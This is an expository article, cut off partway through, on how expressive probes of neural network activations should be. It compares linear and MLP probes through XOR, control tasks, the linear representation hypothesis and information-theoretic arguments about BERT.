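# Linear and nonlinear probes: how expressive a probe of a neural network should be

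## What a probe is and why its expressive power is disputed

A probe is a small model that predicts a property of an input, such as the part of speech of a word, from the internal activations of a larger neural network. The researcher trains only the probe and leaves the network unchanged. If the probe predicts well, the property is in some sense recoverable from the activations. Researchers have used probes since the mid-2010s to study what language and vision models represent. The method takes little compute and works on almost any network, but a probe's score depends on both the probe and the network, so a researcher can overestimate or underestimate what the network represents. Researchers have disputed how powerful a probe should be for nearly as long as the method has existed.

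### Activations, layers and the residual stream

A neural network computes its output in a series of layers, each made up of simple units. A unit multiplies each incoming number by a weight, adds up the products and a constant (the bias), and applies a simple nonlinear function to the total (Jurafsky and Martin, *Speech and Language Processing*, 2024). The most common such function is ReLU, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero. The unit's output is called its activation. The activations of a layer form a vector, often with hundreds or thousands of entries, and a language model produces one such vector at every layer for every token (a word or a piece of a word). This vector is the representation, written h from here on.

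Most current language models are transformers, and the representation that researchers probe in them is usually the residual stream. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, define it as a running sum. The vector for a token starts as an embedding, a list of numbers that depends only on which token it is. Each layer takes a linear projection of the current vector as its input and adds its own output back. The update in *A Geometric Perspective on Next-Token Prediction in Large Language Models* (2026) has two parts:

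new h = old h + attention output + feed-forward output

Attention brings in information from other tokens, while the feed-forward part works on each token separately. Whatever one layer adds stays in the sum unless a later layer cancels it. After the last layer, the model rescales the vector, multiplies it by a matrix and turns the resulting scores into probabilities for the next token. One of the main arguments for linear probes rests on the fact that this final step has almost exactly the form of a linear probe.

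### Training a probe

The researcher first freezes the model's weights and chooses a labelled dataset, such as sentences in which linguists have tagged every word as a noun, a verb and so on. The researcher then runs the sentences through the model and stores each word's representation at a chosen layer together with its tag. Finally, the researcher trains the probe on some of these pairs and tests it on the rest, which are called held-out data.

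In *Probing Classifiers*, Belinkov (2021) writes a probe's score as a function of the model, the model's training data, the probe, and the probe's training data. Someone who uses the score to learn about the model therefore has to separate the model's effect from the probe's, and the dispute over expressiveness is largely about how to do this.

A linear probe computes

softmax(Wh + b)

W is a matrix with one row of weights per label, so each label's score is a weighted sum of the activations plus a constant from b. Softmax turns the scores into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the sum of the exponentials. With two labels, the probe is ordinary logistic regression. The boundary between any two labels is flat. It is a line if h has two entries, a plane if it has three, and a hyperplane if it has more. A property is linearly decodable if a linear probe recovers it with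 high accuracy on held-out data.

The usual nonlinear probe is a multilayer perceptron, or MLP. With one hidden layer, and leaving out the constants, Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, write it as

softmax(W₂ ReLU(W₁h))

The matrix W₁ turns the representation into hidden values, ReLU sets the negative ones to zero, and W₂ maps the result to the probe's output, as W does in the linear probe.

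Linear and MLP probes differ greatly in size. For a representation with 768 entries (the width of the smaller version of the language model BERT) and 17 labels (the number of part-of-speech tags in *Probing LLMs for Joint Encoding of Linguistic Categories*, 2023), a linear probe has 768 × 17 = 13,056 weights. An MLP with 1,000 hidden units, Hewitt and Liang's default, has 768 × 1,000 + 1,000 × 17 = 785,000, about sixty times as many. Other researchers use much smaller hidden layers. With the 64 units used in *Model Internal Sleuthing* (2025), the MLP would have 50,240 weights.

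Weight counts are only a rough guide to expressiveness, though. A probe family is the set of all functions that a given design can compute, and expressiveness is how wide a range of functions that set contains. Take the ReLU out of the large MLP and W₂(W₁h) collapses into (W₂W₁)h, a single matrix times h. The probe still has 785,000 weights, but it can compute nothing that the linear probe cannot. An MLP with ten hidden units, on the other hand, has 7,850 weights, fewer than the linear probe, and can still form bent boundaries that are out of a linear probe's reach. (It also loses some linear functions, because everything has to pass through ten numbers.)

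### Scoring a probe

Accuracy is the share of cases in which the probe's most probable label is the right one. Cross-entropy also takes into account how confident the probe was. It is the average of log₂(1/q), where q is the probability the probe gave to the correct label. A probe that always gives the correct label a probability of 0.9 has a cross-entropy of 0.15 bits, and one that always gives it 0.5 has a cross-entropy of 1 bit. Training adjusts the probe's weights to lower the cross-entropy. For a linear probe, cross-entropy is a convex function of the weights, with no local minima worse than the best fit, so training can be relied on to get close to the best fit, which isn't guaranteed for an MLP.

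For yes-or-no properties, many papers report AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It equals the probability that a randomly chosen positive case gets a higher score than a randomly chosen negative one, with ties counting as half. Random scoring gives 0.5 on average, and a perfect ranking gives 1. Unlike accuracy, AUROC does not depend on the threshold between yes and no.

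Held-out data matter because a probe can overfit, meaning that it fits accidents of its training examples and then does worse on new ones. Even a linear probe can do this. With 768 activations and a constant, it can fit any assignment of two labels to 769 points, however meaningless, provided the points have no special alignment. More expressive probes tend to overfit more when data are scarce. *When and Why Do Linear Bias Probes Fail?* (2026) compared probes for social bias on six language models, with 300 examples, in 72 settings. The MLP's AUROC was a median of 0.015 below the linear probe's, and it was more than 0.005 higher in only four settings. An MLP of decent size can imitate nearly any linear probe, so these losses come from the training data rather than from limits on what the MLP can express.

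### Missing information that is there

A probe may fail because the representation lacks the property, or because the probe family contains no function that recovers it. The standard example of the second case is exclusive-or (XOR). Suppose two activations hold two features, x and y, each either +1 or −1, with all four combinations equally common. The label is their product, which is +1 when the features agree and −1 when they differ. The two activations fully determine the label, and multiplying them recovers it.

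A linear probe gives each case the score w₁x + w₂y + b. Its scores for the two cases in which the features agree, (1, 1) and (−1, −1), sum to 2b, and so do its scores for the two cases in which they differ. A perfect probe would need a positive sum for the agreeing pair and a negative sum for the differing pair, so no perfect linear probe exists. *The XOR Problem*, a textbook chapter, proves this geometrically. The segment joining the two agreeing cases crosses the segment joining the two differing cases, and no straight line can leave crossing segments on opposite sides.

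A line can classify at most three of the four cases correctly. The score x + y − 1, for example, is positive only at (1, 1), so it misclassifies only (−1, −1). Logistic regression does not find such a line. The gradients from the four cases cancel out when w₁, w₂ and b are all zero, which is where the cross-entropy is lowest. The probe then gives every case a probability of 0.5 and has a cross-entropy of 1 bit. Although x + y − 1 has an accuracy of 75%, its AUROC is only 0.5, as it is for every linear score on this problem. It scores the positive cases 1 and −3 and both negative cases −1, so it puts exactly half of the positive-negative pairs in the right order.

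Two hidden units are enough to solve it:

ReLU(x + y) + ReLU(−x − y) − 1

The first term is 2 at (1, 1) and zero elsewhere, and the second is 2 at (−1, −1) and zero elsewhere. The whole expression therefore equals the label, which is +1 when the features agree and −1 when they differ. Jurafsky and Martin work through a similar network and explain that it succeeds because the hidden layer moves two of the four cases to the same point, after which a straight line can separate the classes.

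Whether a linear probe fails on an exclusive-or depends on what the network has already computed. If the network had computed xy itself and added it along a separate direction, a linear probe would find it. For example, in the small network of *Compressed Computation* (2025), the exclusive-or of two input features is linearly decodable, though decoding it takes larger weights than decoding the features themselves.

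### Crediting the model with the probe's work

The opposite error is to conclude that the model represented something that the probe computed. Hewitt and Liang point out that if a representation loses no information about the input, a sufficiently expressive probe with enough training data can learn any task from it. The probe could then succeed even if the network had only copied the input.

They showed this by giving every distinct word in a corpus a random tag, the same wherever the word occurred, and training probes to predict the tags from the representations of ELMo, an early language model. The tags had nothing to do with language, so ELMo cannot have represented them. An MLP with 1,000 hidden units still reached 92.8% accuracy on sentences outside its training set, because its weights had become a lookup table from words to tags. Testing on held-out sentences does not expose this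 memorization because they contain mostly the same words as the training sentences.

Davies and Khakzar (2024) give an extreme example in *The Cognitive Revolution in Interpretability*. Some captioning systems put a large language model on top of a frozen image encoder and train it to describe pictures. By the usual definition, that language model is a very expressive probe, but its fluent captions don't show that the image encoder has learned to write.

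Researchers guard against this error with baselines. The simplest is the accuracy of always guessing the most common label. A more demanding one is the accuracy of the same kind of probe trained on an untrained network, which has the same architecture but random weights. Belinkov notes that probes decode a significant amount of information even from random features, so a high score on a trained network means little without the score on an untrained one. The comparison can also support the use of an expressive probe. For a network trained on the board game Othello, *Emergent World Representations* (2022) found that an MLP probe clearly beat a linear one, while on a randomised network the MLP did almost no better than the linear probe and its error stayed near 26%.

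One can also train the probe on simple features of the input instead of the network's activations, and use its score as a baseline. *When VLMs Destroy What They Know* (2026) probed CLIP, a model that matches images with text, for spatial relations. In the early layers, an MLP probe did better than a linear one and scored up to 0.214 on the paper's measure. The same MLP scored 0.218 from a bag of words, which records the words in a caption without their order, so the early layers gave it no advantage over a word list. Logistic regression on the bag of words scored 0.359, which raises the baseline further and is another case of the simpler probe predicting better.

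*Tokenization and Architecture Jointly Allocate Component Roles in Time Series Transformers* (2026) probed PatchTST, a transformer that forecasts time series, for properties such as volatility. MLP probes reached their best performance at the embedding, the model's first step, whereas linear probes improved at the feed-forward layer. The embedding is a full-rank linear map of the raw numbers, so it preserves their information and does no nonlinear computation. A researcher with only the linear probe might wrongly conclude that the embedding lacked information about volatility, while one with only the MLP probe might wrongly conclude that the model had already computed volatility, when the probe had done so. Comparing the two probes locates the step at which the model turns the raw numbers into a linearly decodable form.

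### The positions

In *The Architectural Bottleneck Principle*, Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2022) sort the views on probe design into four principles. The linearity principle, which they trace to Alain and Bengio's *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes* (2016), is that probes should be linear because a network has to make information linearly separable for its final layer. The maximum information principle is that a probe should be as complex as necessary to extract everything relevant in the representation. The easy-extraction principle is to use the simplest probe that does not sacrifice performance. As a compromise, some researchers would report the whole curve of accuracy against complexity. The architectural bottleneck principle, which Pimentel and colleagues propose, is to build the probe like the component of the model that takes in the representation,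 so that the probe measures how much information that component could use.

Some probes fall between linear maps and deep networks. For example, the attention probe in *Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples* (2026) learns one vector to weight the tokens and another to score them. When the goal is a working detector, as in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026), the best probe, as with any classifier, is the one that performs best at the task.

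## The case for linear probes

### Tracking what a network makes separable

*Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes* starts from a result in information theory that seems to make probing pointless. Each layer computes its output from the layer before it, so by the data processing inequality

I(label; later layer) ≤ I(label; earlier layer)

where I is mutual information, the average number of bits that one variable reveals about another. A perfect probe of unlimited expressiveness would therefore do at least as well on the raw input as on any layer. What the layers can improve is the form of the information. Alain and Bengio illustrate this with a photograph of a lion, shown once as a picture and once as the hexadecimal code of the image. The code contains everything that is in the picture, but only the picture would help someone get away in time.

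The last layer of a classifier is a linear map followed by softmax, so training pushes the representation just before it to be linearly separable. A linear probe on an earlier layer measures how linearly separable the classes already are there. Alain and Bengio trained such probes on ResNet-50, an image classifier with 16 residual blocks, to predict the network's own 1,000 output categories. The probes' error was 99% at the input, 94% after the first block and 31% after the last, and it rose only once, from 76% to 77%. Some of the drop may be due to later probes having more inputs. To keep the probes small, Alain and Bengio pooled each channel into one number, which left 256 inputs after the first block and 2,048 after the last. But the error also fell where the number of channels stayed the same, for example from 77% to 51% over the six blocks with 1,024 channels.

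Some separability comes without any training. In a small network for recognising handwritten digits, layers with random weights cut the probes' error from 8% to 2%, so these curves too need an untrained network as a baseline.

Training acts directly on the last layer alone, and Alain and Bengio concede that separability anywhere else is a by-product. Saphra and Lopez (2018), in *Understanding Learning Dynamics Of Language Models with SVCCA*, turn this into an objection. Most intermediate representations, they argue, are not aimed at a linear readout, so when a linear readout fails, the property may still be there. A word's embedding might hold its part of speech in a form that the recurrent layer above can interpret with the help of context, while a probe without the context cannot. Saphra and Lopez preferred to train a separate tagger and measure how strongly its layers correlate with the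 language model's. (That measure is linear too. It looks for weighted sums of the two sets of activations that correlate.)

The objection is stronger for language models than for ResNet-50. Alain and Bengio probed for categories that the network had to output, whereas researchers often probe language models for properties such as truthfulness, which the last layer doesn't have to separate. Linear probes still do well on many of these properties, often best in the middle layers. Keller and Eisenmann (2026), in *Understanding Large Language Models*, describe a linear classifier that, after some preprocessing, distinguished true statements from false ones with 94% accuracy using layer 12 of the 32 layers in Llama-3-8B. Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, find the same pattern across many studies. They also note that the theoretical work deriving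 linear structure from softmax and cross-entropy covers only the last layer. Nobody has yet explained why the structure is clearest in earlier layers, but pressure from the last layer can't be the whole reason.

### What the next layer can read in one step

A second argument applies to every layer, whatever the network's training objective, because each layer of a transformer takes in the residual stream through a linear map. (The model rescales the vector first, which Elhage and colleagues fold into the map, up to a scaling factor.) A hidden unit of the feed-forward layer computes, for example,

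ReLU(w·h + b)

and w·h + b is exactly the score of a linear probe for a yes-or-no property. If a linear probe can recover the property, a single unit with the same weights could respond to it immediately. Attention heads compute all their inputs with linear maps as well, so a head could pick out tokens that have the property, or copy the property from one token to another.

*Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume et al., 2022) calls such features "linearly accessible" and gives two further reasons to expect them. A unit that matches its input against a template fires more strongly the better the match, which naturally produces a linear code. Linear codes may also help a network generalise, since weights that respond to a direction in one context will respond to it in others.

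Neuroscientists had already reached a similar criterion. Light patterns on the retina contain enough information to identify an object, but few people would say that the retina recognises objects. Neuroscientists sometimes call this problem "decoding from the retina", according to *Probing Artificial Neural Networks* (Ivanova, Hewitt and Zaslavsky, 2021). *Untangling invariant object recognition* (DiCarlo and Cox, 2007) describes it geometrically. About a million retinal ganglion cells carry the image to the brain, so each image is a point in a space with about a million dimensions. As a face turns, moves or changes size, its point travels over a curved surface. The surfaces for two faces don't cross, but they are tangled like two sheets of paper crumpled together, and no flat boundary separates them. In the inferotemporal cortex, a late stage of visual processing, linear classifiers can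 read an object's category from the neurons' firing rates within 300 milliseconds of the image appearing.

DiCarlo and Cox chose linear classifiers because a single neuron could plausibly implement one by summing its weighted inputs and applying a threshold. On this view, information is explicit in a brain region when a downstream neuron could read it linearly. Keller and Eisenmann regard linear probing as essentially the same method as multi-voxel pattern analysis, in which neuroscientists train linear classifiers on brain scans.

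Information may be available for a neuron to read even if no neuron reads it. Kriegeskorte and Douglas (2019) count a pattern of activity as representing information only if it serves to convey that information to downstream regions, which use it to produce successful behaviour. In *Decoding the Brain*, Ritchie, Kaplan and Klein (2017) reject the "decoder's dictum", the inference that if information can be decoded from neural activity, the activity represents it. Their criticism applies to linear decoders too, so the one-step argument supports the claim that information is available, but other kinds of experiment are needed to test whether it is used.

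Ivanova and colleagues also point out that downstream readers are often nonlinear. Dendrites, the branches on which a neuron receives its inputs, perform nonlinear computations, and so do most layers of a language model. A transformer's feed-forward layer applies a linear map, a nonlinear function and another linear map, just as an MLP probe with one hidden layer does. It typically has four times as many hidden units as the residual stream has entries, and it could compute the exclusive-or of two activations in a single pass. *Toy Models of Superposition* concedes that a network can retrieve information from nonlinear codes if it uses several layers, and offers only an intuition that such codes are probably inefficient.

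Much of this disagreement is about how to describe the same event. Suppose the residual stream holds x and y along separate directions, and a feed-forward layer adds their product along a third. Those who favour linear probes say that the layer computed xy, which the model did not have until then. Those who would build the probe like a component of the model are closer to saying that the layer read xy from a nonlinear code, because they are interested in everything the component could extract.

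### The linear representation hypothesis

If models store features as directions, linear probes have the right form for finding them. This is the linear representation hypothesis, which *Toy Models of Superposition* did much to popularise. It treats a representation as a sum

h = z₁a₁ + z₂a₂ + z₃a₃ + …

where z₁ is the strength of the first feature in the input and a₁ is the direction that stands for it. The features themselves can be complicated, nonlinear functions of the text. Only the step from features to activations has to be linear. The best-known evidence comes from word embeddings, where the vector for "king" minus the one for "man" plus the one for "woman" lands near the vector for "queen".

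The strong version of the linear representation hypothesis says that all features are directions, but researchers have found counterexamples, such as days of the week arranged in a circle. The weak version says that some features are directions. Lee and colleagues object that no result could refute the weak version, because its defenders can always say that it doesn't cover a given counterexample. They propose stating the hypothesis for one model, one layer, one feature and one dataset at a time. Under their definition, the feature is linearly represented if some W and b keep the average error of Wh + b below a tolerance fixed in advance, where h is the layer's activation.

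One can then check the hypothesis by training a linear probe and testing it on held-out data. But the hypothesis is a much weaker general justification for linear probes, because success with one feature is weak evidence of success with another. Lee and colleagues describe a search in two open language models, GPT-J and OLMo, for linear maps from the representation of a subject to that of a related object. Such maps existed for relations whose members often occur together in the training data, such as country and capital, but not for rarer pairs, such as company and chief executive.

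A linear probe can also fail when the hypothesis is true. Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026), in *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store*, separate linear representation, which is the sum above, from linear accessibility, which requires that a linear probe can recover each z. With probe vector b₁, the reading for the first feature is

b₁·h = z₁(b₁·a₁) + z₂(b₁·a₂) + z₃(b₁·a₃) + …

Every term after the first is interference from another feature. A model that stores more features than it has activations cannot make all of these terms zero, so it must keep them small enough that their total stays within the permitted error. Suppose there are m possible features, of which at most k are present in any one text. Nonlinear decoding can recover all the features present from on the order of k log(m/k) activations, while linear decoding needs nearly k² log m. Ignoring the logarithms, doubling k doubles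 the number of activations needed for nonlinear decoding and quadruples it for linear decoding.

Garg and colleagues also show that adding a constant and an activation function to each linear probe hardly helps. A linear probe with those additions is a single unit of the next layer. Interference that makes linear probes fail would therefore largely make single units fail too, and in that respect a linear probe fairly indicates what one unit could do.

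### Using the direction

A linear probe for a yes-or-no property consists of a vector w and a constant, and researchers can use w for more than prediction. Because the residual stream is the sum of the token's embedding e and the outputs o₁, o₂, … of all earlier components, the probe's score splits exactly into

w·h + b = w·e + w·o₁ + w·o₂ + … + b

A linear probe's score on the residual stream is a sum of terms, each contributed by one attention head or feed-forward layer. A researcher can therefore see which components added information about the property to the stream, though not where that information came from. An MLP probe's score doesn't split this way, because one component's effect on a ReLU depends on what all the others have added.

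The same vector w can be used to intervene on the representation h. Adding a positive multiple of w to h raises the probe's score, and subtracting (w·h / w·w)w removes h's component along w. If the model's output then changes as predicted, this is evidence that the model uses the direction, which the probe's accuracy alone could not show. An MLP probe provides no single direction to add, because the change that most increases its score varies from one representation to the next.

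However, the direction that best reads a feature may differ from the direction along which the model writes it. Garg and colleagues illustrate this with features for "cat" and "happy". In a two-activation version of their example, the model writes "cat" as (1, 0) and "happy" as (1, 1). The perfect probe for "cat" is then (1, −1), the first activation minus the second, because "happy" adds equally to both and cancels out. The perfect probe for "happy" is (0, 1), the second activation alone. Adding the "cat" probe's vector to a representation raises the "cat" reading by 2 but also lowers the "happy" reading by 1, whereas adding (1, 0) raises "cat" by 1 and leaves "happy" unchanged. Steering a model with a probe's weights may therefore change properties that the probe was built to ignore. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) adds that directions can change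 from layer to layer and are rarely exactly orthogonal, so a vector that works at one layer may not work at another.

### Leaving the computation to the model

Perhaps the most common reason to prefer a linear probe is that it can compute less on its own. For example, suppose a network takes a picture of a multiplication, such as 7 × 8, and produces a picture of the answer. Its early layers recognise the two digits, its middle layers multiply them, and its late layers draw the result. A linear probe predicts the product poorly until the middle layers have computed it, but an MLP probe can predict it as soon as the digits are decodable, because the probe can learn the multiplication table itself. A researcher with only the MLP probe would place the multiplication several layers too early.

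The linear probe fails in the early layers for the same reason that it fails on exclusive-or. If each digit has its own separate code, the probe's scores for 0 × 0 and 1 × 1 must have the same sum as its scores for 0 × 1 and 1 × 0, but the true products add up to 1 for the first pair and 0 for the second. Restricting the probe to linear functions only prevents it from doing nonlinear work, so the example depends on the operation. If the network added the digits instead, a linear probe that predicts the answer as a number would also succeed too early, because it can add the digits itself.

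In 2019, Hewitt and Manning used a probe to recover distances in syntax trees from word representations. Lee and colleagues note that the probe was linear to keep it from learning to parse. Ivanova and colleagues add that a simple probe's success is also more interesting, because there is no obvious reason for a highly nonlinear network to represent the property so simply.

Linear probes can still memorise, and their capacity to do so grows with the width of the representation. A theorem by Thomas Cover implies that a linear probe on 768 activations can fit half of all possible two-way labellings of 1,538 points, provided the points have no special alignment. The residual stream of a large model can have tens of thousands of entries. Hewitt and Liang assigned random tags to words and found that linear probes learned many of them, though fewer than MLP probes did. The first layers of Inception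 v3, an image classifier, have a few million activations. Alain and Bengio gave each probe a random 1,000 of them, partly to avoid overfitting, which would have made the scores meaningless. Researchers can also reduce memorisation by limiting the rank of W, penalising large weights or using more training data. A test set of unseen words would expose any word list that the probe has memorised.

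## The case for the most powerful probe available

A linear probe misses information that a model encodes nonlinearly. In *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020) argued that researchers who want to measure how much information a representation holds about a property should use the best predictor they can train, however complex it is.

### How a probe measures information

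Let T be the property, such as a word's part of speech, and R the representation. The entropy of T is the average uncertainty about the label, in bits:

H(T) = average of log₂(1/p(t))

where p(t) is the share of cases with label t. Two equally common labels have an entropy of 1 bit, sixteen have 4 bits, and a label that never varies has none. The conditional entropy H(T | R) is the uncertainty that remains once the representation is known. It is the average of log₂(1/p(t | r)), where p(t | r) is the true probability of label t given representation r. Mutual information is the difference between the two:

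I(T; R) = H(T) − H(T | R)

Nobody knows p(t | r), so nobody can compute this directly. A probe supplies a guess, q(t | r), and its cross-entropy is the average of log₂(1/q(t | r)). Since log₂(1/q) equals log₂(1/p) + log₂(p/q), taking averages gives

cross-entropy = H(T | R) + D

D is the average of log₂(p/q), known as the Kullback–Leibler divergence. It is zero if the probe's probabilities match the true ones and positive otherwise. Putting this into the definition of mutual information gives

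I(T; R) = H(T) − cross-entropy + D ≥ H(T) − cross-entropy

A probe therefore gives a lower bound on the information in the representation, and the bound is too low by exactly D. Suppose H(T) is 1 bit. If a linear probe has a cross-entropy of 0.9 bits, the representation holds at least 0.1 bits about the property. If an MLP has a cross-entropy of 0.4 bits, the representation holds at least 0.6 bits. Both bounds are correct, but the MLP's is more informative and shows that the linear probe's was at least 0.5 bits too low. In the extreme case of exclusive-or, a linear probe gives a bound of zero, while a small MLP can give a bound of nearly 1 bit.

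The inequality applies to the probe's average cross-entropy on new data, so the researcher has to estimate the bound on held-out examples. Pimentel and colleagues' slogan "Bigger Probes are Better" is therefore a little misleading, because better prediction tightens the bound, and a bigger probe can overfit and predict worse. For each estimate in their experiments, they trained 50 probes of varying size and depth and kept the one with the lowest cross-entropy on validation data.

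### "Encoded" or "learned"

Hewitt and Liang asked whether a probe's high accuracy means that the representation encodes linguistic structure or that the probe has learned the task. To separate the two, they used a control task with random word tags. They defined a probe's selectivity as its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task. On part-of-speech tagging, the MLP scored 97.3% and the linear probe 97.2%, but the MLP's selectivity was 4.5 points and the linear probe's was 26.0.

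Pimentel and colleagues called the question of whether a probe reads the representation or learns the task a false dichotomy. A probe learns the task by bringing its predicted distribution q(t | r) close to the true distribution p(t | r), which depends on the representation. A probe that learned the task perfectly would have a cross-entropy of H(T | R), the lowest possible. If the representation were pure noise, the best possible probe would just predict how common each label is, and its lower bound on mutual information would be zero. On this view, a good score always reflects what the representation contains, because learning can uncover information in the representation but can't add any.

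The argument is sound, but it uses "information" in a broader sense than most people do when they say that a model represents something. For example, if each word is assigned a random tag, ELMo's representations have high mutual information with the tags because they identify the word. The link between word and tag comes only from the probe's training data, but mutual information is defined as if all such links were already known.

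Pimentel and colleagues also objected to penalising memorisation. They argued that selectivity favours probes that are bad at memorising, even though people learn much of a language, including its words, by heart. This is a fair point about language, but it doesn't address the worry about expressive probes, which was that the memorised information might be stored in the probe rather than in the model.

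### Why total information cannot tell models apart

Pimentel and colleagues then drew a consequence that undermines their own measure. Let S be the sentence and R the sequence of representations that BERT computes from it. By the data processing inequality, R cannot hold more information about the property than S does. Now suppose that no two sentences ever produce the same representations. Then some function turns R back into S, and the inequality also applies to that function, so S can't hold more information than R:

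I(T; S) ≥ I(T; R) ≥ I(T; S)

BERT's representations must contain exactly as much information about syntax as the raw sentence, and so must those of any other model that gives different sentences different representations. A perfect probe would therefore measure the same amount of information in all of them. Pimentel and colleagues write that such a probe "provides insights about language and not about the actual representations".

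They defended the premise by noting that there are only countably many sentences but uncountably many vectors, so two sentences are extremely unlikely to share exactly the same vector. *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* (Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues, 2025) has since proved the premise for decoder-only transformers, which read text from left to right. If the activation functions are smooth enough and the initial weights come from a continuous random distribution, then with probability one no two prompts give the same final vector at their last token, either before training or after any finite number of training steps. The theorem does not cover BERT, which reads in both directions. The paper also reports no collisions among about five billion pairs of prompts in real models.

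Since the theorem holds before training, an untrained transformer has as much information about syntax as a trained one. The bound makes the difficulty exact. For two models A and B that both keep sentences distinct, I(T; R) is the same, so

A's bound − B's bound = B's D − A's D

Any difference a probe finds between the models is a difference in D, which counts as error in the argument for powerful probes. Better probes shrink D for both models, and the difference disappears as the probes approach perfection.

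The result does not hold for every network. A ReLU layer outputs all zeros for any input that makes all its units negative, so it can map different inputs to the same output. In *Layer-wise Input Recoverability in Deep Neural Networks*, Spiridonov, Rahmansetayesh and Baldi (2026) trained decoders to reconstruct small patches of each convolutional layer's input from the layer's output in nine image classifiers. In seven of the nine, a linear decoder recovered about 100% of the input's variance at the first layer whose filters cover more than one position, but only 10% to 40% at the last such layer. Where layers compressed their input, wider nonlinear decoders kept recovering more, so Spiridonov and colleagues treat their figures as lower bounds, much as Pimentel's argument would suggest. The choice of decoder had less effect on the comparison between trained and random weights. In 18 of 20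 cases, the same weights preserved more of the input whether measured with the linear decoder or the widest nonlinear one.

### The encrypted label

A representation can fully determine a label and still not help a probe learn to predict it. Suppose it consists of a sentence's serial number and label, encrypted together with a strong cipher and a fixed secret key. The serial number gives every sentence a different code. Without it, each label would have a single code, which a probe would learn at once. Each code corresponds to one label, so H(T | R) is zero, and with two equally common labels the representation holds the full bit of information about them. A probe with the key built in would have a cross-entropy of zero, but one that had to learn from examples would do no better than chance on new sentences. Its cross-entropy would be 1 bit, so its lower bound on the mutual information would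 be zero.

The key has to stay the same across sentences. If a new coin toss decided whether to flip each sentence's label, the result would be equally likely to be 0 or 1 whatever the label was, so the mutual information between the two would be zero. *Cryptographic Nature* (2015) gives this independence of message and code as the condition for secrecy. A one-time pad meets it by using a fresh random key as long as the message. With a fixed key, the information is present, and the only obstacle is the computation needed to extract it.

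*A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints* (Xu, Zhao and colleagues, 2020) makes the same point with RSA, a widely used cipher. Plain and encrypted text have the same mutual information with any label, but people and learning algorithms can predict far more from the plain text. *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (Finzi, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) traces the problem to the assumption in Shannon's theory that the observer has unlimited computation. An observer with limited time and no key cannot distinguish the output of a good pseudorandom generator from noise, although a short program produced it.

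A model's activations can contain information that a probe has trouble reading. Nikolaou and colleagues illustrate this with an algorithm that recovers a prompt from the activations at every position of one layer. It runs candidate tokens through the model until one reproduces the activations at the first position, then moves on to the next. It recovered 20-token prompts from GPT-2 Small without error. The algorithm works because it has access to the model's weights. An MLP trained on labelled examples doesn't, so it may fail to find information that is there.

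### Eleven languages

Pimentel and colleagues tested their approach on multilingual BERT in eleven languages, including English, Czech, Tamil and Basque. They wanted to know how much BERT's representations add to what can be learned from the word alone. Their control was fastText, which gives a word the same vector in every sentence. They trained one set of deep MLPs on BERT's representations and another on the fastText vectors, and defined the gain as the difference between the two cross-entropies.

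The entropy of English part-of-speech tags was 3.61 bits. The fastText probe left 0.39 bits of uncertainty and the BERT probe left 0.23, a gain of 0.16 bits, or 4.4% of the entropy. On part-of-speech tags, BERT did better than fastText in only five of the eleven languages, and never by more than 9%. On dependency labels, such as subject and object, it did better in all eleven, but the gain was under 5% in five of them and reached 12% only in English.

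Pimentel and colleagues concluded that BERT encoded little more about syntax than a simple baseline did, and that part-of-speech tagging was a poor test of representations because most words are unambiguous. They estimated that knowing the word left less than 0.3 bits of uncertainty about its tag in every language but Marathi, though these estimates are probably low. However, their 12% figure for BERT's gain is a share of the total entropy, most of which the word alone had already removed. For English dependency labels, BERT greatly reduced the uncertainty that remained, from 1.00 bit to 0.45, and accuracy rose from 78% to 91%.

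These results come from an early transformer and are weak evidence about current models, but they are still useful for judging the method. In six languages, the estimated gain on parts of speech was negative, by as much as 0.13 bits in Turkish. If BERT's representations identify the word, the true gain cannot be negative, because they already contain any information the fastText vector could add. The probes on BERT must therefore have been further from perfect than the probes on fastText.

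A second control, one-hot vectors, supports the same conclusion. These vectors have a separate entry for each word, so they identify words as well as fastText vectors do and in principle hold the same information. But the probe trained on them left 0.64 bits of uncertainty about English tags, compared with 0.39 for fastText, partly because it could only guess the tags of words missing from the training set. BERT did better than this weaker control in all eleven languages, by 7% to 31%. Even the best of 50 deep probes largely measured how easy the information was to learn from a limited dataset.

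### Ease of extraction

The obvious reply is that researchers wanted to measure ease of extraction. In *Conditional probing*, Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues (2021) accept the mathematics but conclude that estimating mutual information "is not the goal of probing". They point out that a representation that gave each sentence its own integer would have as much mutual information with any property as BERT's, but BERT's is more useful because BERT has already done some of the computation needed to extract the property. They instead measure V-information, which counts only the information that a chosen family of functions can extract.

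Pimentel and colleagues had anticipated the reply. They acknowledged that BERT might make syntactic information easier to extract and urged researchers to define ease of extraction rigorously, but did not attempt a definition themselves. They noted that counting a probe's layers would not be enough, because an MLP with a single hidden layer can approximate any continuous function if it has enough units.

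Pimentel and Cotterell (2021) revised the framework a year later in *A Bayesian Framework for Information-Theoretic Probing*. They concede that the earlier analysis applied only with unlimited data, when nobody would need a pretrained model. Their new measure is the number of bits a learner gains from the representation after training on N examples. They allow powerful probes, with up to two hidden layers and 1,024 units per layer, and limit the training data instead. Repeating the experiment with datasets ranging from one example to a whole corpus produces a learning curve. A property is easy to extract from a representation if this curve rises quickly.

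Unlike mutual information, this measure can be negative. On dependency labels with little data, BERT and similar models had negative scores because the probes overfitted and predicted worse than a baseline that used only label frequencies. With more data, the scores became positive, and ALBERT, a BERT variant, did best in English. Random word vectors slowly approached fastText's level, as expected if both identify the word. For the encrypted label, the score would stay near zero for any dataset a researcher could collect.

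This seems to measure what the earlier framework left out. But the ranking of two representations can then depend on the amount of data and on how the probe learns, so a single number is no longer enough to tell which one holds more information.

### Comparing the criterion with control tasks

Zhu and Rudzicz (2020), in *An information theoretic view on selecting linguistic probes*, defend Hewitt and Liang's question with Pimentel's own equation. Rearranged, it reads

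cross-entropy = H(T) − I(T; R) + D

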